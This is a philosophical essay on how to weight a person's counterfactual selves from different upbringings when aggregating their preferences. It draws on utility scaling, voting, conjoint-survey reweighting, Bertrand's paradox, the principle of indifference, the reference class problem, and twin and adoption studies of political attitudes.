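Rescaling one self's utilities works like changing her weight, so the choice of units alone can also decide the answer. Suppose someone gives the three Maras equal weights but multiplies the village Mara's utilities by five. The scores are then 1.67 for the farm, 1.53 for giving and 0.47 for studying, so Mara buys the farm. Keeping the original utilities but giving the village Mara a weight of 5/7 and the other two 1/7 each produces the same ranking, with every score multiplied by 3/7.

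The same trick can turn any set of weights into equal weights. With $n$ selves, multiply each self's utilities by $n\,w(h)$ and then average them equally:

$$\sum_h \frac{1}{n}\,\big[n\,w(h)\,u_h(x)\big] = \sum_h w(h)\,u_h(x).$$

So someone who gives all three upbringings equal weight can still get any of the three answers by choosing the units. To get the idealised result, she multiplies the city Mara's utilities by 2.4 and the others' by 0.3. If we saw only the final ranking, we couldn't tell whether she thought the city upbringing deserved more weight or that the city Mara wanted things more intensely. The example of the two farmers deciding whether to plant has the same problem.

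The unanimity and lottery results don't depend on the units. Multiplying a self's utilities by a positive number never changes which of two lotteries she prefers, so the cottage can't come first whatever units we use. But the distance result does depend on the units. If we multiply the village Mara's utilities by five, she prefers the farm to giving by 2 instead of 0.4, and the spread for that pair rises from 1.4 to 3.

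### Letting the selves vote

Majority voting avoids the problem of units because it counts only which of two options each self prefers. If each Mara has one vote, giving the money away beats the farm by two votes to one, and beats studying abroad by the same margin.

But voting needs weights too. Giving each Mara one vote weights them equally, and someone who thinks a village childhood was much more likely than the others has the same reason as before to give the village Mara more votes. Buying the farm wins if the village Mara gets 80% of the votes, and studying abroad wins if the city Mara does. All three sets of weights in the table therefore produce the same winners by voting as by averaging.

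Voting and averaging can still disagree, because a self with more than half the votes always wins, however mild her preference. With 60% of the weight, the village Mara wins the vote and buys the farm. But giving the money away has the higher average at that weight, because she also quite likes that option, while the other two selves don't want the farm at all.

Voting can also fail to produce a winner. If the city Mara preferred the farm to giving the money away, then with one vote each the farm would beat giving, giving would beat studying, and studying would beat the farm. Averages can't form a cycle like this because they are numbers.

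Political scientists have had a similar argument about voter surveys. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average effect these surveys report can favour one kind of candidate when most voters prefer the other. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces one of their examples, in which five voters rank four candidates. Three rank the Republican man first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Democratic woman. The other two rank the Democratic woman first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Republican man. Within either party, three of the five voters therefore prefer the man. But those three rank men only one place higher than women on average, while the other two rank women two places higher, so the average over all five voters favours women.

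### Reweighting a real survey

In a *conjoint experiment*, researchers show people pairs of invented profiles with randomly chosen attributes, such as two candidates for office, and ask them to choose one. They usually report the effect of changing one attribute, such as the candidate's gender, averaged over the other attributes. That average needs weights for the different kinds of candidate. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai) reviewed articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% of those using the method gave every profile the same weight. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice of weights.

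They then reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates who differed in 13 ways, including party, age and views on abortion. With equal weights, being a woman barely changed a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (−0.09 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.71 to +1.48). But many of the invented candidates were unlike real ones. Two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with three of the 296 Republican legislators in the Congress of 2017–2019.

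The effect of gender was nearly zero before de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress. With those weights, Republican women were 1.98 points less likely to be chosen than Republican men, and Democratic women were 5.69 points more likely than Democratic men.

These figures look more precise than they are. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the original answers, assumed it was correct and simulated 100 new experiments with more realistic candidates. Their narrow confidence intervals (from 4.13 to 7.25 for the Democratic women) measure how precise a new experiment of this kind would be if the model were right. They also reweighted the original data directly, and the uncertainty was much larger. For presidential and congressional candidates together, they estimated a disadvantage of 2.87 points for Republican women and an advantage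 of 2.84 points for Democratic women, and both confidence intervals included zero.

De la Cuesta and colleagues' second example is statistically stronger. It uses a 2017 experiment by Peterson, in which 1,059 people chose between candidates after seeing their parties and a varying number of other facts about them. De la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the data in two ways, as if voters saw each of the other facts 20% of the time or 80% of the time. They estimated that belonging to the voter's own party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 61.87 points (confidence interval 57.34 to 66.40) when voters knew little and by 38.21 points (33.69 to 42.73) when they knew a lot. The two intervals are far apart. Changing the weights greatly changed the size of the effect but did not reverse its direction.

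Even a large change in the weights doesn't always matter. Female presidential candidates were at a similar disadvantage under equal and realistic weights, because the effect of gender hardly depended on a candidate's other attributes. De la Cuesta and colleagues calculate the difference between the two averages by multiplying how much the effect varies between profiles by how much the weights change. Similarly, when the weights in Mara's averages change from $w$ to $w'$, the gap between two options changes by $\sum_h [w'(h) - w(h)]\,g(h)$. If the gap $g$ is the same for every self, this sum is zero whatever the weights.

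They also found that the difference between the results under equal and realistic weights for Democratic women running for Congress came from many attributes, with party accounting for less than a fifth of it. One or two labels may therefore not be enough to describe an upbringing. Weights that are realistic about where Mara might have grown up but ignore her schooling, health and friends could be just as misleading as equal weights.

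The comparison with Mara has limits. The survey respondents judged the profiles, whereas Mara's counterfactual selves do the judging. The surveys also measure every effect in percentage points, so nobody has to compare one self's units with another's. *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs* discusses how strange combinations of attributes may confuse or frustrate respondents and so change their answers. Mara's average doesn't have this problem, because the village Mara wants the farm just as much whatever weight she gets. And de la Cuesta and colleagues could base their realistic weights on data about actual legislators, but nobody has data on the childhoods Mara didn't have.

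## Why not weight every upbringing equally?

Equal weights require no data about the childhoods Mara didn't have. They also seem to let us avoid arguing about whether a village childhood is likelier or better than a city one. If we have no reason to count one of the three Maras more than another, giving each a weight of 1/3 looks like the only neutral choice.

This reasoning resembles the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to tell apart get equal probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace based his account of probability on it in 1814, and John Maynard Keynes later named it. The principle is hard to do without in easy cases. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Someone with no other evidence who feels sure it was the gardener is making a mistake, and Schwarz doesn't see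 what other rule she is breaking. Anyone who wants to count Mara's selves equally has to decide what to count, just as a user of the principle has to decide which possibilities to treat as equal, even though Mara's weights aren't degrees of belief.

### Counting villages

Suppose someone who knows the countryside points out that farming villages can be in the hills or in a valley, can keep cattle or grow grain, and can have a railway station or not. That makes eight kinds of village. Mara would grow up with the same wants in all of them, but the list now has ten upbringings, and equal weights give each of them 1/10. The averages are

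$$U(F) = 0.80, \qquad U(D) = 0.8(0.6) + 0.1(0.6) + 0.1(1) = 0.64, \qquad U(T) = 0.1(1) + 0.1(0.4) = 0.14.$$

Mara gives the money away when the list has three upbringings and buys the farm when it has ten, although we have learned nothing more about what any upbringing would have made her want. Dividing the village into five kinds would have been enough to make her buy the farm. If someone had instead divided the city households into four kinds and left the village whole, she would have studied abroad.

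The same thing happens with probabilities. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, give the example of a book whose colour we don't know. If we treat "colourful" and "not colourful" as equally likely, the chance that it is colourful is 1/2. If we instead treat seven colours, black and white as equally likely, the chance is 7/9.

One reply is to merge all the upbringings that lead to the same wants, which turns the eight villages back into one. But real villages would almost never produce exactly the same wants. If the Mara from the hills valued giving the money away at 0.59 instead of 0.6, she would count as a separate self with a full share. We could merge selves who are nearly alike, but then we would need a rule for how alike they have to be. We would also have to defend ignoring the number of childhoods that lead to the same wants, since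 some people might think that number should matter.

We could also do the opposite and use the most detailed list possible. Philosophers have similarly proposed that someone who doesn't know which of several observers she is should give each observer equal probability. *Against Self-Location* (2024) objects that she could instead divide the possibilities into portions of equal mass, which would make her more likely to be a heavy observer. Counting each observer once still needs a reason, even if it seems more natural. Childhoods that differ by degrees also can't be counted the way observers can, or the way we can count the members of society in John Harsanyi's theory, whose impartial observer has an equal chance of being each of them.

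### Hours and squared hours

Suppose Mara's wants depend on how much attention her parents give her, which could be anything from zero to two hours a day. With less than an hour, she grows up wanting what the village Mara wants, and with more than an hour, what the city Mara wants. If we spread the weight evenly over the hours, half of it falls below one hour. The farm and studying abroad then score 0.5 each, and giving the money away wins with 0.6.

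Now suppose we record the square of the hours, which runs from zero to four. One hour is still 1, so an even spread puts only a quarter of the weight below the change. The farm scores 0.25, giving the money away 0.6 and studying abroad 0.75, so Mara studies abroad.

Weights that are even on one scale are uneven on the other. If $x$ is the number of hours of attention, weights that are even over $x^2$ have density $x/2$ over $x$. Childhoods with nearly two hours of attention therefore get about twice as much weight as those with about one hour, and childhoods with almost no attention get almost no weight.

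Sensible scales can also give different weights, not just odd ones like squared hours. Suppose Mara's school could have had anywhere from 10 to 40 pupils per teacher, and what she wants depends on whether it had fewer than 20. Spreading the weight evenly over pupils per teacher puts a third of it on schools with fewer than 20, while spreading it evenly over teachers per pupil puts two thirds there.

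Bas van Fraassen's cube factory is the best-known example of this kind. In Schwarz's version, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm. If we spread the probability evenly over lengths, the answer is 1/2. But such a cube has a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre out of a possible 8, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8.

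The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had found an even harder case in the 1880s. He asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- Fix one end of the chord and spread the probability evenly over its angle to the tangent there, from 0 to 180 degrees. The long chords are those between 60 and 120 degrees, so the answer is 1/3.
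- Fix the chord's direction and spread the probability evenly over its distance from the centre. The long chords are less than half a radius away, so the answer is 1/2.
- Spread the probability evenly over the area in which the chord's midpoint could lie. The long chords have midpoints in a circle half as wide, with a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Shackel and Rowbottom say the trouble arises because the set of chords has no measure of its own. A stretch of line has a length, but to measure a set of chords we first have to match the chords to something else, such as angles or points. For any number from 0 to 1, there is a way to match them that makes the probability of a long chord equal to that number.

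Any weights on Mara's hours of attention can be made even by a choice of scale, provided they are spread over the whole range without gaps or lumps. If $G(x)$ is the share of the weight on childhoods with at most $x$ hours of attention, the weights are exactly even on the scale $y = G(x)$. So a person who can choose the scale can say that she weights all upbringings equally, however heavily she favours attentive parents.

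### What is left of the principle?

Philosophers disagree about what these examples prove. Shackel thinks in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024) that the principle of indifference has to be true. If we have no more reason to expect one card than another from a shuffled pack, it makes no sense to give them different probabilities. But the principle also contradicts itself, because it gives three different probabilities of drawing a long chord. His book *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2024) proposes a more general principle that limits where the principle of indifference applies.

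Gyenis and Rédei (2015) argue in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* that the chord example shows only that describing the same events with different labels can change their probabilities. Even if they are right, someone advising Mara still needs to know which labels to use.

According to *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), the principle gives a single answer if the question is unambiguous and we apply it where the randomness occurs. That is good advice for someone throwing sticks at a circle, but it is less clear where the randomness occurs in Mara's case. The obvious candidate is the series of accidents that led her parents to raise her in the village, but weights based on those accidents would reflect how likely each upbringing was, so they needn't be equal.

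Other defences of the principle concern evidence. *How to be indifferent* applies it where a person's evidence supports no possibility more than another, and offers guidance for cases where different ways of dividing the possibilities seem to require incompatible probabilities. In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva bases it on comparative judgements, such as being more confident of one thing than of another, without assigning numbers. This might make the principle defensible for beliefs, but Mara's average needs numbers because it multiplies utilities by weights.

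Philosophers also disagree about how the principle relates to chance. Some have argued that it follows from the Principal Principle, which requires our confidence to match the chances we know about, but Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) reject that argument. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (Gallow 2023) argues that spreading confidence evenly is incompatible with following the chances for people who think that chances are something over and above the pattern of what actually happens.

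### Looking for symmetries

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's problem has one correct answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes starts from what the question leaves out. Bertrand didn't specify how big the circle is, where it is or which way the observer is facing, so if there is a definite answer, it can't depend on any of these. Let $r$ be the distance from the circle's centre to the chord's midpoint, and $R$ the radius. If turning the circle or changing its size makes no difference, the probability density for the midpoint must be

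$$f(r) = \frac{q\,r^{q-2}}{2\pi R^q}$$

for some positive number $q$. This rules out the angle method. It allows $q = 1$, which is the same as spreading the probability evenly over distances, and $q = 2$, which spreads it evenly over the area. To choose between them, Jaynes imagines a long straw lying across two slightly displaced circles, so that it makes a chord in each. If moving the circle makes no difference either, only $q = 1$ works, and the probability of a long chord is 1/2. He and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed with the prediction.

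However, Jaynes's answer depends on imagining the chords as tossed straws. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same three symmetries can give any of Bertrand's answers, because what they require mathematically depends on how we imagine the chord being chosen. Shackel had also argued that Jaynes's use of symmetry fails to resolve the paradox.

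It is hard even to find symmetries among upbringings. Rotating a circle leaves the problem unchanged, but swapping Mara's village for the city changes what she wants. Swanson's *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives a rigorous version of the principle, which treats two possibilities alike when we can exchange the terms that describe them without changing anything we know. This version gives an even spread for a point on a circle, because no starting point is special, but it gives no answer for a number we know only to be between 0 and 1.

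We can get an answer by defining a second number, but the answer depends on how we define it. If the second number is one minus the first, the first number's distribution must be symmetric around 1/2, so half the probability is below 1/2. Another of Swanson's definitions puts half the probability below 1/3. If the first number were Mara's daily attention as a fraction of two hours, half the weight would be below one hour with the first definition and below forty minutes with the second. Swanson warns that adding the second number changes the problem, because we can no longer tell which number was the original.

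We could still require weights that are the same whether we measure attention in hours or squared hours. Spreading the weight evenly over the logarithm of the hours achieves this, because $\log x^2 = 2\log x$. But the logarithm falls without limit as the hours approach zero, so the weights can't add up to one unless we choose a minimum. If every childhood includes at least a quarter of an hour of attention, two thirds of the weight falls below one hour. With a minimum of one minute, 86% does, and Mara buys the farm. We have now reached all three answers using hours of attention. If we instead spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the hours in the day she spends without her parents' attention, the share below one hour of attention is back to 49%, and she gives the money away.

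### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also promoted a more general method, which is to choose the weights that commit us to as little as possible beyond what we know. The usual measure of this is Claude Shannon's entropy,

$$H(w) = -\sum_h w(h)\log w(h),$$

which is higher the more evenly the weights are spread. If all we have is a list of upbringings, equal weights have the highest entropy, so the method depends on the list just as the principle of indifference does. On the list of three upbringings, equal weights have an entropy of 1.10 (using natural logarithms), and giving the village 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has only 0.64. On the list with eight kinds of village, those same shares have the highest possible entropy, 2.30, while giving the villages a third between them has 1.79.

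To stop the list from mattering, we can compare the weights with a *base measure* $m$, a set of starting weights, and maximise

$$-\sum_h w(h)\log\frac{w(h)}{m(h)}.$$

If $m$ gives the eight villages a third between them, dividing the village no longer changes the result. But this expression is never above zero, and it is zero only when $w = m$, so without further information we get back the weights we started with. Shackel and Rowbottom make the same complaint about the chords, that the method adjusts a starting distribution to new information when the difficulty was that we had none.

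They also tried the method on the chords without one, using Shannon's formula for continuous quantities. Infinitely many distributions then have unbounded entropy, so none is the maximum. Nor do these distributions all give long chords the same probability. If they did, it would have to be 1/2, because every such distribution that favours long chords has a mirror image that favours the rest. The same argument gives 1/2 for chords shorter than half the triangle's side, and 1/2 for chords between half the side and the whole side. But those two groups make up all the chords that aren't long, so their probabilities should add up to 1/2, not 1.

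### Most childhoods are strange

Mara's three childhoods are all quite ordinary. A list of every conceivable childhood would mostly contain very different ones.

Schwarz describes a parallel problem about ravens. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens in the world, each black or white, and the 100 we have seen were all black. We should be fairly confident that the rest are black too. But there are $2^{900}$ ways to colour the other 900, and nearly all of them are disorderly mixtures of black and white. If every colouring is equally likely, the chance that the rest are all black is one in $2^{900}$.

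Childhoods have the same structure. Eighteen years contain about 6,570 days, and Mara could have spent each of them in the village or with the academics in the city. If we give every possible sequence of days the same weight, more than 99.99% of the weight goes to childhoods in which she changes homes between 3,100 and 3,500 times, or about every other day. Her actual childhood, spent entirely in the village, is one of $2^{6570}$ sequences.

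Harmful childhoods would outnumber good ones for a similar reason. If a child needs twenty things to do well, and each can be present or missing, fewer than one in a million combinations includes all twenty.

This would matter less if the strange Maras' wants cancelled out. Let $\varepsilon$ be the combined weight of the ordinary childhoods, $R(x)$ the average utility of option $x$ to the Maras who had them, and $B(x)$ its average utility to all the others. Then

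$$U(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,B(x) + \varepsilon\,R(x).$$

If $B$ is the same for every option, the ordinary Maras determine the result, however small $\varepsilon$ is. But when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, even a slight overall preference among the other Maras outweighs the ordinary ones, and there probably would be such a preference. For example, a Mara who changed homes every other day as a child might want a place of her own most of all, and buy the farm for that reason.

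If we left the strange childhoods off the list, we would have to say whether we were excluding them because they are too unlikely or too harmful, and equal weights were supposed to let us avoid such judgements.

### Favouring simple childhoods

Schwarz would handle the ravens differently, giving equal probability only to hypotheses that are equally simple and equally specific, and more probability to simpler ones. Ray Solomonoff made this precise by measuring a hypothesis's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates the data it predicts. If $K(h)$ is that length in bits for a record of childhood $h$, we could make the weights proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$. A short program can print "village" 6,570 times, but for most of the disorderly sequences no program is much shorter than the sequence itself, so stable childhoods would get far more weight than they do when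 we count every sequence equally.

However, the length of a description depends on the language. Schwarz points out that a suitably invented language can express any theory in a single letter. He thinks there must be a privileged language for measuring simplicity, but he doesn't know how to define it. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits, which matters less and less to a scientist as her data accumulate. No such data accumulate about Mara's childhoods, so the difference can still matter. If switching languages shortens the description of the city childhood by ten bits and leaves the lengths of the others unchanged, the city Mara's weight relative to the others becomes 1,024 times as large.

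Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity*, use program length differently, to measure how close an imagined world is to the actual one. Weights based on closeness would favour childhoods like the one Mara had, so they would not be equal in any ordinary sense. They would need the same defence as giving extra weight to the actual self.

It is also unclear why simplicity should matter here. Schwarz favours simple hypotheses because this explains how we can learn about ravens we haven't seen. Mara isn't trying to predict which childhood she had, and having a childhood that is easy to describe doesn't seem to make a woman's wants deserve more weight. Favouring simplicity would also give more weight than most to a childhood spent alone in an empty room, eating the same meal every day, because it is one of the simplest.

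## Can the weights follow how likely each upbringing was?

If each upbringing's weight is the probability that Mara would have had it, very unlikely childhoods, such as growing up alone in an empty room or changing homes every other day, hardly count, however many of them we can describe. These *realistic weights* also don't depend on how we list or measure the upbringings. If a village childhood had a probability of 0.8 and we split village childhoods into eight kinds, the eight probabilities still add up to 0.8. The probability that Mara's parents would give her less than an hour of attention a day is the same whether we record hours or squared hours.

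Weighting upbringings by their likelihood is clearly right in one situation. Suppose Mara's grandmother writes her will shortly before Mara's birth and wants to leave her the farm, money to give away or a place at a foreign university, whichever Mara will value most as an adult. The grandmother doesn't know where the child will grow up, but one of the possible Maras will exist and receive the gift, so she should weight them by how likely they are. It is also clear which facts she should take into account, because she should use everything she knows.

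By the time Mara inherits her money as an adult, everyone knows she grew up in the village. To give the other upbringings any weight, we have to set aside some of what we know, and the weights depend on how much we set aside.

### Where history starts to vary

One way to set knowledge aside is to pick a moment in Mara's life and ask what could have happened from then on. Suppose that in each of her first ten years, her parents had a 6% chance of moving to the city. A move during those years would have turned her into the city Mara, and a move after them would have changed nothing.

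If history can vary from her birth, the chance that she stays in the village is $0.94^{10}$, or about 0.54. The farm scores 0.54, studying abroad 0.46 and giving the money away 0.60, so she gives it away. If history can vary only from her third birthday, the chance that she stays is $0.94^7$, or about 0.65, and she buys the farm. The answer switches when the starting point is set at about 21 months old, an age that doesn't seem to matter in any other way. If history can vary only from her tenth birthday, the village gets a weight of 1, and the average is just what she already wants.

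Starting early in Mara's life allows much bigger changes than a move to the city. On Kripke's view of identity, we can start as early as her conception. A clinic could then freeze the embryo for twenty years or implant it in a woman on another continent. If we hold only Mara's origin fixed and weight each childhood by how likely a human child in general is to have it, her counterfactual selves will have upbringings as varied as humanity's. What she "would have wanted" will then be roughly what people want on average, apart from any difference her genes make.

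We can also choose directly which facts to hold fixed. Suppose for simplicity that all children grow up in one of the three ways in Mara's table, and that any farming childhood would have given her the same wants as the village Mara. The weights here are invented.

| Facts we hold fixed | Weights (village, city, aid workers) | Farm (F) | Give away (D) | Study abroad (T) | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
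| Her parents | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.17 | F |
| Her district, but not her parents | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.44 | D |
| Her country, but not her district | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.82 | T |
| Not even her century | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.09 | F |

The farm comes first again in the last row because most people before the industrial age lived off the land. People who favour different rows can agree on all the facts, because each row could correctly describe how common the three upbringings are in some group Mara belongs to.

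### The reference class problem

This is an example of the *reference class problem*. The probability we give to a single case depends on the group we compare it with, and every case belongs to many groups. John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. Insurers face it when a smoker who runs marathons applies for a policy, because smokers die younger than average and marathon runners don't.

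Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which we have reliable statistics. For Mara, that might be farmers' daughters in her district. But she may also be a teacher's granddaughter, and if we have good records for farmers' daughters and for teachers' granddaughters but none for girls who are both, his advice doesn't settle which records to use. With perfect records, the narrowest group would contain only Mara, who grew up in the village, so the advice would be useless because it would give that upbringing all the weight.

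Another reply is to keep adding facts for as long as they change the probability. This makes sense for an insurer predicting how long a particular person will live, but we aren't trying to predict where Mara grew up. Her father's refusal to sell his land and the good school at the end of the road both made the family more likely to stay, so adding these facts moves the weights towards her actual childhood. As we add more facts like these, her other possible upbringings get less weight, which leaves less to average.

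Alan Hájek has argued that probabilities are relative to some condition. On this view, a village childhood has a probability of 0.8 given Mara's parents and 0.15 given only her country, and neither number is more real than the other. This seems right about probability, and anyone who uses realistic weights should say what those weights are conditional on. But Mara has only one inheritance, and this view leaves her with four answers, each correct given a different condition.

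Physics doesn't help much either. We could hold fixed the complete state of the world at her birth and derive the chances from the laws of nature. But we would still have to justify starting at her birth, and nobody could calculate the chances. If the laws are deterministic, the state of the world on that day already settled that she would grow up in the village, so the village would get a weight of 1 again.

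### Which causes does she embrace?

Perhaps Mara can choose the facts by asking which causes of her wants she regards as part of herself. Hanson asks this question about people in general in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. He observes that people learn their values in one culture, and that those values give little guidance about worlds very unlike it. To extend their values, people have to look for a pattern in their past choices and intuitions, and they will treat whatever doesn't fit as an error. Knowing what caused their values can help them find a deeper pattern, but only if they can decide which causes to embrace and which to reject as random.

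Mara should hold fixed the causes she embraces and can let the causes she rejects vary as they might have in reality. If she accepts her genes and parents but thinks of her school as luck, she should average over the schools she might have attended.

Hanson describes two extremes. A person could embrace every random influence on every choice she has ever made. Or she could see herself as a product of genetic and cultural natural selection, whose core aim is to keep succeeding under that selection. Her other values would then be guesses about how to succeed, and she would drop any that stopped working. Hanson finds the first extreme hard to accept and sees no principled place to stop between the two, so he is tempted to take natural selection as his core, though he can see why that might feel awkward.

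Neither extreme leads to realistic weights. If Mara embraces everything, all the facts stay fixed and she buys the farm. If her core aim is to have descendants who thrive, her three selves' wants are guesses about how to achieve it, which can be right or wrong, as beliefs can. We should then give more weight to the selves who guess well, however likely their childhoods were. It would be even better to ignore all three and find out which option helps her descendants most. Realistic weights need a position between these extremes, where Hanson couldn't find a principle.

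One of his readers replied that a person can consistently know that her values are contingent and apply them anyway. The reader thought that unless there are objective moral facts, she has nothing to discover and can only choose. Another reader asked Hanson to imagine that his descendants turn into mouse-like rodents, which friendly aliens carry all over the galaxy. Hanson would presumably prefer a smaller number of intelligent descendants confined to Earth, even though the rodents do much better at natural selection. This is a good objection to taking natural selection as one's core, since it suggests that people care what their descendants are like. But it doesn't help Mara decide which of her own causes to embrace, and if she simply chooses, she will choose by the values that the village gave her.

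### From a population to one person

Realistic weights also need a table of what each upbringing would have made Mara want. There is a standard recipe for questions of this kind, which Chang (2025), in *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model*, sets out in three steps. It uses a model in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on one hidden factor:

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(V_i),\, U_i),$$

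where $\mathrm{Pa}(V_i)$ stands for the direct causes of $V_i$, and $U_i$ for everything else that affects it. We first use what we know about a person to infer her hidden factors. Then we set the variable of interest, here her upbringing, to a different value. Finally we keep the hidden factors as they were and calculate what follows.

Let $L$ be how much someone wants to own land, on a scale from 0 to 10, and let $H$ be 1 for a village childhood and 0 for a city one. Suppose $L = 4H + U$. Mara grew up in the village and scores 9, so her $U$ must be 5. If she had grown up in the city, $H$ would be 0 and her score would be 5.

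This worked because the model has only one hidden trait and assumes that a village childhood adds four points for everybody. People probably differ in how much a village affects them, so a better model might be $L = A + BH$, where $A$ is how much someone would want land after a city childhood and $B$ is how much a village childhood would add. All we know about Mara is that $A + B = 9$. She might have $A = 5$ and $B = 4$, $A = 9$ and $B = 0$, or $A = 1$ and $B = 8$. The city Mara could want land just as much as the village Mara does, or hardly at all.

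Chang makes the same point with a model in which infinitely many combinations of fifty hidden factors fit the only two observed variables. He recommends assuming some distribution of these factors and updating it on what we know about the person, which gives a narrower population of people like her. We still have to decide which population to start from, so the reference class problem comes back. Chang also limits his method to alternatives that are still possible for someone, which rules out a city childhood for Mara.

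The recipe doesn't produce weights. When we set Mara's upbringing to "city", we cut its links to its causes. This is right for filling in the table, because most children of academics also inherit academics' genes, and Mara wouldn't have. But without those links, we can't calculate how likely a city childhood was, so we have to estimate that separately.

Better data would help less than one might hope. Suppose researchers could assign thousands of babies to villages and cities at random, and that 60% of the village group and 40% of the city group grew up wanting land. Those results could fit two very different cases. In the first, 40% of people would want land after either childhood, 20% only after a village one, and 40% after neither. In the second, 60% would want it only after a village childhood and 40% only after a city one. Mara grew up in a village and wants land. The chance that a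 city childhood would have removed that wish is one third in the first case and 100% in the second.

Experiments can measure an average effect because they compare groups. No one grows up twice, so they can't compare one person's two childhoods.

### Twins and adoptees

Most of the evidence on how upbringing affects what people want concerns political and social attitudes. Much of it comes from comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that a fraction $g$ of the variation in some attitude comes from genes, $c$ from surroundings that make twins alike, and $e$ from everything else, including errors of measurement. The correlation should be $g + c$ for identical twins and $g/2 + c$ for fraternal twins, so we can solve for all three:

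$$g = 2(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}}), \qquad c = 2r_{\text{fraternal}} - r_{\text{identical}}, \qquad e = 1 - r_{\text{identical}}.$$

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) studied two such attitudes in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for collective security, established conventions and little social change. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a hierarchy of groups that favours one's own. In the earlier studies they review, genes account for 30% to 50% of the variation in authoritarianism, and surroundings that twins share account for 10% to 30%. For social dominance, genes account for about 30% on average and shared surroundings for about 10%.

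These estimates depend heavily on the measurements. Kandler and colleagues also cite an earlier study that combined people's own answers with those of others who knew them. After correction for error, the correlations for authoritarianism were 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, and for social dominance they were 0.66 and 0.62. The formulas then attribute 56% of the variation in authoritarianism to genes and 32% to shared surroundings, but for social dominance the figures are 8% and 58%. The estimates are unreliable partly because people tend to choose partners with similar politics. This makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formulas assume, so the formulas overstate the effect of shared surroundings.

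To deal with this, Kandler and colleagues added parents and other siblings to their analysis of 1,440 German twin families, with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They found that genes mattered about equally for authoritarianism and social dominance. After correcting for error, they attributed 14% of the variation in authoritarianism and 37% of the variation in social dominance to experiences particular to one person. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism in ways that didn't depend on genes, but had no clear influence of this kind on social dominance.

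The researchers had expected genes to matter more in the older groups, but found no significant difference. Surroundings that only the twins shared mattered for authoritarianism among the adults but not among the fifteen-year-olds, which is surprising because most adult twins have left home. But the study measured each attitude with just four questions, whose answers weren't very consistent with each other, and it compared different people at different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up.

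Identical twins are also the closest real thing to two versions of one person, since they have the same genes, parents, country and year of birth. If two people's scores have a correlation of $r$, the typical difference between them is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the difference between two strangers. With the corrected correlations above, identical twins differ about 35% as much as strangers in authoritarianism and 58% as much in social dominance. So even with all those facts held fixed, Mara's selves could still disagree, probably more about some things than others.

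Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly, because adoptees don't inherit their genes from the parents who raise them. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby et al., 2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. It found that, for most of the seven attitudes measured, both parents had influenced their children through genes and in other ways. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism. The environment parents provided mattered most for general political orientation and egalitarianism, and its influence lasted long after the children grew up.

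Even so, parents are far from deciding their children's politics. In a study of 4,852 parent-child pairs by Hatemi and colleagues, fewer than half of the children both correctly perceived their parents' party and adopted it, according to PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*. Some of the others may have wanted to follow their parents but been wrong about which party their parents supported. So holding Mara's parents fixed doesn't necessarily fix what she learns from them.

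### Why a small share proves little

For several reasons, we can't safely conclude from a small shared share $c$ that upbringing hardly matters and that all the Maras would want much the same things.

The share $c$ covers only what makes siblings alike. An upbringing also includes the friend one sister made and the teacher the other one hated, and these go into $e$. So do the effects of parents who push one child towards farming and put another off it by doing exactly the same things. (Errors of measurement also go into $e$, so we can't simply count all of it as upbringing.)

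Variance shares are also squared quantities, which makes effects look smaller than they are. Suppose shared surroundings account for 10% of the variance in an attitude. Moving a child up by one standard deviation in those surroundings then moves the attitude by $\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 0.32, standard deviations. If the surroundings follow a bell curve, moving from the 5th percentile to the 95th moves the attitude by about one standard deviation.

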